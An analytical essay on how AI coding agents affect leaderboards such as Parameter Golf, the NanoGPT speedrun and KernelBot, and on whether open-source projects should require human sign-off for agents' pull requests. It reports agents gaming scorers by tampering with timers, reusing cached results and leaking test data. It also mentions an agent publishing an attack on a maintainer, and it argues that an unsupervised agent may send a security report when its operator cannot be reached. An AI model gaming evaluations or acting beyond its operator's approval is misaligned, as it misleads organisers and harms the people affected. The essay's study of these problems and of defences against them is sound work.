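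OpenAI didn't mention Aiden when it credited that entry to dexhunter, the GitHub account of a Weco engineer who built the agent. A recruiter reading the leaderboard would have thought the engineer was very talented. That may well be true, since building Aiden takes skill, but it's a different skill from finding a better way to compress a model.

Calling the runner-up "the best human" also exaggerates the difference between the two, because almost everyone in the contest used agents. One company's automated system was competing with people who used their own coding agents, often on small budgets. Aiden ran on a single node (one server) of H100s for 22 days, which allows an experiment every 24 minutes. If the node had eight chips, like the contest's own machines, renting it at the $21.52 an hour that Maio paid would have cost over $11,000. Maio made the entries described above for about $80,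 and had to discard slow rented machines. One in Japan took 216 milliseconds per training step, while one in India with nominally the same chips took 91. Jiang puts Aiden's share of the contest's visible computing at no more than 4%, which is still a lot for one of a thousand contestants.

### Shared credit on the NanoGPT speed record

Aiden's case resembles the NanoGPT speedrun, an older contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100s as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records on its main track and cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes.

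Four of those records credit an AI agent alongside a person. The agents are Hiverge, Locus, Aster and Station, all from teams that build such systems for research. Station found that compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug people had missed for months. The other improvements were useful too, but the record history doesn't show whether the person chose the idea, corrected the agent or only started it running.

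The leaderboard's history also doesn't show how much computing the agents used or how many attempts failed. If one agent finds an improvement in 20 experiments and another finds the same one in 20,000, their entries look the same, though the first result is far more impressive and much cheaper to repeat. Human contestants don't report their failed attempts either, but a person can test only a limited number of ideas in a week.

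Organisers could fix much of this by asking for a few extra lines with each record: what the person decided, which agent and models did the work, how many experiments they ran and what those cost. Contestants could lie, and a company might not want rivals to know its costs. But even rough figures would help readers compare an agent's result with a person's.

### KernelGuard

Contests for fast code have a different problem with agents, because a program can fake its speed. In KernelBot's contests, people and agents write kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips, and a public scorer times each one. Some entries have tampered with the timer. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of program, also found agents' code that reused results from an earlier timed run. Its scorer therefore checks answers with randomised inputs and clears part of the chip's memory before each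 measurement.

In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe KernelGuard, a defence they added to three live KernelBot contests for AMD chips. It combines fixed rules written by experts, a check for speeds that the hardware could not physically reach, and an AI judge that looks for other tricks. When the judge flags a trick with high confidence, the finding becomes a new fixed rule, which takes much less compute to run than the judge.

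The contests received 182,798 submissions over 32 days. Before KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacked, compared with 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) afterwards.

However, 152 false entries could still take over a ranking, because a hack can record a better time than any legitimate program could achieve. If they were spread evenly, each contest would have about 51, enough to fill the top 50 places if the ranking showed every entry. Contests usually show only each contestant's best result, but if each cheating account sent five hacks, there would be about 30 such accounts, or ten per contest, enough to fill the top ten. Organisers can remove the hacks they find, so a single unnoticed hack may do more harm than the 152.

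The before-and-after comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from KernelGuard. A few agents can send a huge number of entries. Suppose ten accounts had each sent 400 of the early hacks and then left because they had finished. Without those 4,000 entries, the early rate would have been 0.65%, so most of the drop would have happened without any new defence. The contestants or the stage of their work may also have changed. If contestants learned to hide their tricks from KernelGuard, the count of known hacks would fall even if they cheated as often as before.

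A randomised trial would address most of these problems. The organisers could randomly assign half of the accounts to KernelGuard from the start, and check the other half's entries only after the contest, before announcing the winners. If they then examined both groups in the same way, the difference would show what KernelGuard had prevented. KernelGuard probably caused much of the drop, since it directly blocks known hacks, but its share could be anything from modest to nearly all.

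### Separate tracks, reruns or no ranking

Some organisers separate contestants by how much of the work people do. At the MLSys 2026 conference, a contest based on FlashInfer, a library of kernels for language models, had two modes for each task. In one, the agent had to run the whole process, according to SyFI (2026), a University of Washington team that won there. Separate tracks make results easier to interpret and let people compete without having to outspend a company.

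Separate tracks for people and agents are hard to enforce if contestants work on their own machines. Someone in an agent-only track can give the agent a hint, and someone in a track for people can submit an agent's code by hand. Transcripts help detect the hints but not the agent's code. A track without AI would have made little sense in Parameter Golf, where nearly everyone used it. Divisions based on something the organisers control are easier to enforce. The organisers can run all the agents themselves with the same model, as in the Gemma contest, or set a spending limit and charge every agent for its computing.

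Rerunning entries is the best protection against invented scores. In Parameter Golf, training and evaluation could each take ten minutes, so three runs of an entry took up to an hour and would have cost about $22 at Maio's price. Checking all 47 records this way would cost about $1,000, and checking 2,000 submissions would cost about $43,000. OpenAI could afford either, but volunteers would have to check only the leaders. Rerunning RoyiRa's entry, however, would probably have produced the same score of 0.1003, because the leak was in the entry's own code.

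Better contest software could have prevented that leak. The scorer could require a program to give its probabilities for every possible next piece of text, check that they add up to 100%, and only then reveal the correct one. This would have excluded the faulty caches and SLOT automatically, though it would make evaluation slower. Restricting access to test data helped Weco when it used an agent to improve a fraud-detection program. The agent's best solutions from 18 runs had 13 leaks of test data when a single function handled both the training and test data. After Weco separated the two, there were none.

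Organisers can also drop the ranking. Advent of Code, a popular series of programming puzzles each December, had a global leaderboard for its fastest solvers for ten years. Its creator, Eric Wastl, removed it, and Advent of Code (2026) still doesn't have one. He says that the leaderboard put stress on him, the servers and many users. Some people attacked the site by flooding it with traffic, and others wrongly concluded from their times that they were bad programmers. He also complains of people going "way outside the spirit of the contest". That could include using AI, which people often assume was the reason for the removal, but his explanation doesn't mention it.

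In a separate answer, Wastl advises against using AI for the puzzles, comparing it to sending a friend to the gym and expecting to get stronger yourself. Dropping the ranking works well for Advent of Code because people can enjoy the puzzles without it. KernelBot and Parameter Golf would lose more by dropping theirs, since much of their work came from people trying to beat the best score. Advent of Code still has private leaderboards, and Wastl lets the people who run each one decide whether members may use AI. A group of friends or colleagues can rely mostly on trust to enforce such a rule, but a public contest with a thousand strangers can't.

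## Whether a human should have to sign off

Contest organisers mostly let agents enter and check the submissions afterwards. Open source maintainers more often want a person to approve an agent's work before it reaches them, and most of their published AI policies require a human in the loop. But "human in the loop" and "sign-off" can refer to any of four requirements, and a person can meet one without meeting the others.

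### Four demands

| Demand | What a person does | What the project gets |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Agrees to post the submission before it goes out | Nothing arrives that no person chose to send |
| Understanding | Reads the work and can answer questions about it | Someone to discuss the change with |
| Certification | Declares that they have the right to submit it | Some protection against copied code |
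| Acceptance | Decides, as a maintainer, whether to take it | Control over its own code |

The sender has to meet the first three demands, and the maintainers have to meet the last. CNCF, a foundation that hosts cloud software, published an account of how its project Kyverno adopted an AI policy after receiving 20 pull requests in 15 minutes. The account points out that open source always has a human in the loop, the maintainer who reviews the pull request, and argues that contributors need one on their side too.

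webpack makes all three demands of contributors, who have to read what a model wrote before posting it, be able to answer questions during review and have the right to contribute it. But someone can easily do one of these without the others. An operator can approve a draft unread, and a programmer can certify code under the Developer Certificate of Origin without being able to explain it.

People can also take responsibility for work they haven't checked. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tests how AI reviewers handle wrong patches that look right. An AI agent drafted the paper, and AI models classified some of the reviews with no human check. The authors disclose this and take full responsibility for the paper. Readers therefore know who is accountable for any mistakes, but accepting responsibility didn't make mistakes less likely.

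### The argument for sign-off

The case for making the sender sign off has five premises:

1. Someone must be able to answer for every submission.
2. An AI agent can't do that.
3. A person who signs off on a submission becomes answerable for it.
4. Signing off also filters out bad work, because senders have to spend some of their own time checking it.
5. The good work that the rule keeps out is worth less than the trouble it prevents.

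If all five premises hold, a project should refuse agents' submissions that no person has signed off on. The last premise has to hold even if a project wants the rule only for the sake of responsibility or only to save reviewing time.

### Someone who can answer

A person who answers for a submission explains it, repairs it, stops the agent if it misbehaves and bears the consequences. Many reviewers want such a person. Before reviewing an AI-written change, 41.8% of respondents to the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* looked for evidence that a known human would maintain it. One wrote, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output". A larger share, 66.5%, wanted the tests to pass first.

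Projects have always accepted patches from people who then disappear, which is one objection to requiring human sign-off. This works for small fixes, because maintainers can see everything that matters and are willing to look after the code themselves. They need someone else to answer when the problem isn't visible in the code, such as a function copied from another program, or when an agent won't stop sending requests.

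Dependabot is a harder case, since it opens pull requests without anyone approving each one, and maintainers have tolerated it for years. But the maintainers answer for it, because they chose to run it and can switch it off. The OpenInfra Foundation also makes an exception for well-documented automated processes that named people manage. These bots support the first premise but weaken the conclusion, because a person can answer for a whole process without approving every post.

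An agent can only partly answer for itself. It can explain and repair its code, often within minutes, so it may do better on those two points than a busy contributor. But it can't hold rights in the code, pay for damage or be ashamed, and banning it achieves little if its operator can start the same agent under another name. The second premise therefore holds for certification and bearing consequences, but only partly for understanding.

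### What a signature adds

A signature makes someone accountable only if the project can find them or they risk losing their reputation there. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, could have signed every commit with an invented name. The third premise is therefore weakest for the strangers whose agents cause most of the complaints.

The project also can't verify that the signer read the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which 28 developers were unreliable at recognising machine-written code, and it must be harder still to tell whether a person has read such code. Asking the contributor a question helps a little, but they can paste the question into a chatbot.

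Timing sometimes shows that nobody reviewed an agent's work properly. Kyverno received 20 pull requests from one sender in 15 minutes, or one every 45 seconds, so unless the sender had prepared them earlier, nobody read them properly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching whether people's review time falls while their approval rate stays the same, and planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user notices. A company can run these checks on its own staff, but an open source project can't run them on an outside operator because it has no access to the operator's drafts.

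Someone who signs without reading is still answerable, and arguably more to blame for having claimed to check. The rubber-stamp objection therefore weakens the third premise only a little, but it weakens the fourth much more, because an unread submission hasn't been filtered at all.

### How carefully people check

The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50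 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful. They were also approving single commands, whereas signing off on a pull request is one larger decision. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that people take larger decisions more seriously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats this kind of approval fatigue as a recognised weakness and describes alternatives such as reviewing a plan before the agent starts and flagging irreversible steps.

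Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its other actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, such as running commands or reading secret files. Among the rest it was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The figures are self-reported, and the sample isn't representative. But few people exaggerate their carelessness in a survey, so the real figures could well be higher.

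Even people who are trying to find mistakes miss many of them. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written statement of what should always be true of its result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct statements accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance, and they were about equally confident in both. Plain-English explanations didn't help overall, and poor explanations made people more confident than no explanation did.

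Passing tests can add to this false confidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used a coding agent to write Python functions. Some of the agent's mistakes made the visible checks fail, while others passed them but broke a less obvious requirement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a study of this kind with 36 participants. They felt confident but missed the mistakes that passed the checks, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. Larger changes may worsen the problem. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labelling the code as AI-written had no clear effect.

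Maintainers aren't necessarily more careful than contributors. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no visible human review on 84% of 33,596 agent pull requests. In repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people, a person visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of each kind. These figures leave out people who read the code without responding, but they suggest that there is usually little record of a human decision, whoever wrote the code.

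### Whether sign-off filters out bad work

The worked example on review time shows how much the quality of checking matters. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 15 are good. A maintainer takes an hour to review each patch, and a good one is worth five hours. The operator checks the patches first and sends the maintainer those that look right.

| How the operator checks | Good patches sent | Bad patches sent | Project's balance in hours |
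|---|---|---|---|
| Sends everything | 15 | 85 | −25 |
| Catches 14% of the bad ones, as the testers did with dangerous commands | 15 | 73 | −13 |
| Judges as accurately as Kaufman and Murali's programmers | 11 | 43 | +1 |
| Catches 80% of the bad ones and keeps every good one | 15 | 17 | +43 |

The error rates come from different tasks, so the middle rows are only illustrations. An operator who rejects no good patches must catch about 30% of the bad ones for the project to break even. A careful programmer could probably do that, but someone hurrying through a queue of patches could not.

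Sign-off can also help by slowing people down. If reading a patch takes half an hour, an operator with ten hours a week can send at most 20 a week, however poor their judgement. But this works only on people who read the patches. Careless operators can approve them unread, so the rule mostly burdens honest ones. It still gives maintainers a reason to close a request that its sender can't explain, and people who send unread work out of ignorance may stop once they know it's unwelcome.

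The fourth premise is therefore true only of conscientious senders, and nobody has measured what share of senders are conscientious. It also doesn't show that the checker has to be human. If an AI reviewer caught 80% of the bad patches, projects would save more time by requiring senders to run it than by requiring them to read their patches.

### AI reviewers

People often cite a comparison by Chowdhury and colleagues as evidence against AI reviewers. Projects merged 45.2% of the agent pull requests on which only AI reviewers had commented (127 of 281), and 68.4% of those on which only people had (804 of 1,176). Both groups come from the 2,456 pull requests, out of 3,109 in the study, on which no reviewer had formally approved the change or asked for revisions.

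This doesn't show that people review better. The AI reviewers couldn't approve anything, so people decided which requests to merge. Bots usually comment automatically, while maintainers tend to comment on requests they find interesting. Even if the bots' comments had made no difference, the requests that no person discussed would probably still have had the lower merge rate.

The bots also did different things. Of the 98 requests closed after comments from bots alone, 36 had comments from a GitHub security scanner, which comments when it finds something suspicious. Another problem is that 20% of the bot-reviewed requests were still open, against 10% of the others. Without the open requests, the figures are 56% and 76%, a slightly smaller gap.

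Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that noisy comments led people to abandon requests, since in 60% of the closed requests at most 30% of the AI comments raised an important problem. But they didn't sort the comments on merged requests this way, so those could have been just as noisy. A better study would plant faults in patches, assign the patches at random to human or AI reviewers, and record how many faults each reviewer found, how many false alarms they raised and how long they took.

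In an Anthropic experiment, people and an automatic AI check reviewed the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People blocked only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to just under 90%. Anthropic doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to running systems themselves.

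There is less evidence on code. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, had a second company's agent check 20 pieces of a coding agent's work, and it found something that mattered in eight. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Automated review, like human review, can also approve work without checking it properly. Xu and Chen found that their own software had counted one review as successful when the reviewer had received only part of the work, and another when the reviewing program had ended with an error.

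People still point out relevant code elsewhere in a project, which most AI reviewers haven't done. Farrag examined 92,042 human comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent should have used. The method misses many such references. An earlier study cited by Chowdhury and colleagues found that developers acted on 60% of human review comments but at most 19% of those from any AI reviewer. Distrust of the tools may explain some of that gap. An AI reviewer with access to the whole repository could also learn to point out existing code.

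Agents may already catch some kinds of mistake better than tired people do, and they will probably improve. That weakens the case for relying on human sign-off to catch mistakes, but even a better AI reviewer can't be held responsible for what it misses. A project could therefore require an AI review to save time and a named person to answer for the result, even if that person is the weaker reviewer.

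### Good work that the rule keeps out

If a project requires a person to sign off on an agent's patches, the agent's operator can still read a good patch and sign it. The project loses only the good patches that nobody will spend half an hour on. If the person who paid for the agent doesn't think a fix is worth half an hour, maintainers have little reason to spend an hour on it.

This reply is weaker for very small fixes. Suppose an agent corrects 1,000 broken links across a project's documentation, and a program can check each one in a second. A person might take days to read all the corrections and would add almost nothing. The project could instead approve the task once, as projects do with Dependabot.

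Understanding code also takes more work than approving it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project in which reading all the code was unrealistic. It cites a practitioner whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. It also cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people finish a first task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of their advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the program without the agent. A project that requires understanding will therefore lose much of the speed that agents offer. I expect this to be worthwhile for code that volunteers have to maintain for years, though no study has counted how much useful work sign-off rules keep out.

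### Other ways to limit bad submissions

Projects have alternatives to approving each submission, and they can combine several of them.

| Measure | What a bad submission costs the sender | Who answers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on open requests | A place in the queue | Nobody new | Operators who spread their requests over many projects |
| Refundable deposit | Money | Whoever paid | People with little money, and disputes over refunds |
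| Trial area for agents | Very little | The operator, if listed | Someone has to look through the results |
| Permission per agent and task | The permission | A named operator | Agents with no record, or with a new model |
| Later audit and expulsion | Access to the project | The account's owner | Harm that nobody can undo |

Caps on volume are the easiest measure to introduce. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 17.5% of the 171 usable proposals for team rules involved such limits or similar controls on the queue. Caps protect maintainers' time but don't identify which requests deserve it.

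A deposit does more to separate good work from bad, because people who expect a refund lose little by paying. Suppose a project pays $1,000 for a real vulnerability, and someone has an AI-written report with a 2% chance of being right. Sending it is worth $20 on average. If the sender had to put down $25 and lost it when the report was wrong, they would lose $4.50 on average. Someone whose report had an 80% chance of being right would still make $795 on average.

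None of the projects described so far charges a deposit, and there are good reasons to hesitate. Twenty-five dollars is a lot for a student in a poor country. Maintainers would have to handle payments and argue about refunds, and a project that kept the money would profit from rejecting people. It would be fairer to refund every honest attempt, including wrong ones, and give forfeited money to charity, but maintainers would then have to decide which attempts were honest.

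A trial area lets agents work without taking up maintainers' time. Parameter Golf has a separate board for agents' results. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories shared a preprint server for twelve weeks and reviewed one another's studies. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly put right mistakes in their own claims before their studies were published. An open source project could similarly let agents merge changes into a separate copy of its code, then adopt whatever proved useful. But somebody would still have to find the useful changes, and agents may copy one another's mistakes, as they did with invalid entries in Parameter Golf.

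The best alternative to approving each post is to permit a particular agent to do a particular task. Vercel comes close to this by trusting its own tested agents, although a person still makes the final merge. Keeping the task narrow makes the agent's record informative, and the permission should lapse when the operator changes the model or instructions. Even similar agents may need different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems with almost the same accuracy, in which people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

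Auditing changes after they are merged suits those that are easy to undo, but it can be slow. If an agent merges 20 changes a month, one of them bad, and maintainers audit one change in ten, they will take ten months on average to find a bad one. Expelling the agent then works only if its operator can't return under a new name. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions, so operators could help by keeping better records.

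For a volunteer project that gets submissions from many strangers, a sensible default is to cap agent submissions and require a named person who understands each change. Agents that do one narrow job well can then earn permission to post without approval.

### Three cases

In the third, hypothetical case, an agent searching for bugs finds a serious security flaw in a widely used library while its operator is asleep.

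| Demand | Matplotlib agent | Aiden | Agent that finds a flaw overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approved the posting | No, by the operator's account | Unclear | Not until morning |
| A person understood the work | Apparently not | Its builders probably could explain it | Not until morning |
| A person certified the right to submit | None is known to have | Unclear | Needed for a patch, not for a report |
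| The receiving side accepted it | Maintainers refused | OpenAI accepted seven records | Maintainers decide |

Approval alone might not have stopped the matplotlib pull request. The patch looked reasonable, and an operator glancing at it could easily have said yes. An operator who had to understand the work would have needed to read the issue and might have learned that the project was keeping it for beginners. No project's sign-off rule applied to the attack on Shambaugh, because the agent published it on its own blog. Only a requirement that the operator approve all public posts would have covered it, and the operator would have had to set that requirement themselves.

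Aiden caused much less trouble, though there is no clear evidence that a person approved each entry. It had the quality gate that Jiang describes and an account owner the organisers could contact, and OpenAI reproduced its records anyway. Requiring the owner to approve every pull request would have added little.

Overnight work like that in the third case is already common enough for companies to advertise it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer whose agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning. Waiting until the operator wakes is usually the right choice for a security flaw too. If there is a 1% chance each day that an attacker finds the same flaw, a seven-hour wait adds about a 0.3% chance that one does. Posting a fix in public could be far worse, since it would show attackers the flaw before users could install the fix.

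If the agent finds evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, it should try to wake its operator. Anyone who runs a bug-hunting agent overnight can arrange to be woken. Most of these alarms may be false, since only about one report in six to curl this spring described a confirmed vulnerability, and a false alarm should wake the operator rather than a volunteer. If the operator doesn't respond, the agent could send one private report through the project's security channel, marked as unreviewed, with a demonstration of the flaw and the operator's contact details.

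webpack's policy would forbid even that report, because its rule on human review covers security vulnerabilities. A narrow exception for active attacks would be better, with the operator losing it after a false claim. The operator can approve the exception before going to bed, so a person has still agreed to the posting in general, and has to be ready to explain it in the morning.

### Leaderboards and code

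Leaderboard organisers don't have to maintain entries, so they have less need for a person who understands every line. They mainly need to know whether the score is real, and a human signature is poor evidence of that. RoyiRa's Parameter Golf entry came with a table that marked every rule as passed, but the entry was invalid because its probabilities didn't add up to 100%, and a signature would not have changed that.

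Organisers need someone to certify what they can't see themselves, such as how many attempts the entrant made and whether anyone edited the logs. One named person can do this for all of an agent's entries, and can also withdraw an entry or stop the agent from flooding the leaderboard. Approving each entry separately matters only if there are too many entries, and a limit on entries addresses that more directly.

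Some boards already rely on open records instead of sign-off by the sender. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which ranks systems on reasoning tests, names each entry's human authors and lets the community examine the entry, while the organisers decide what qualifies. Prime Intellect, an AI company that set models to work on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, publishes the models' logs, working notes and monitoring reports.

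The stricter rule for code applies again when someone wants to add a winning entry, such as a fast KernelBot program, to an open source project. Because the project's maintainers would have to look after the code, whoever proposes it should understand it and answer for it, even if an agent wrote it and the leaderboard didn't require human sign-off.
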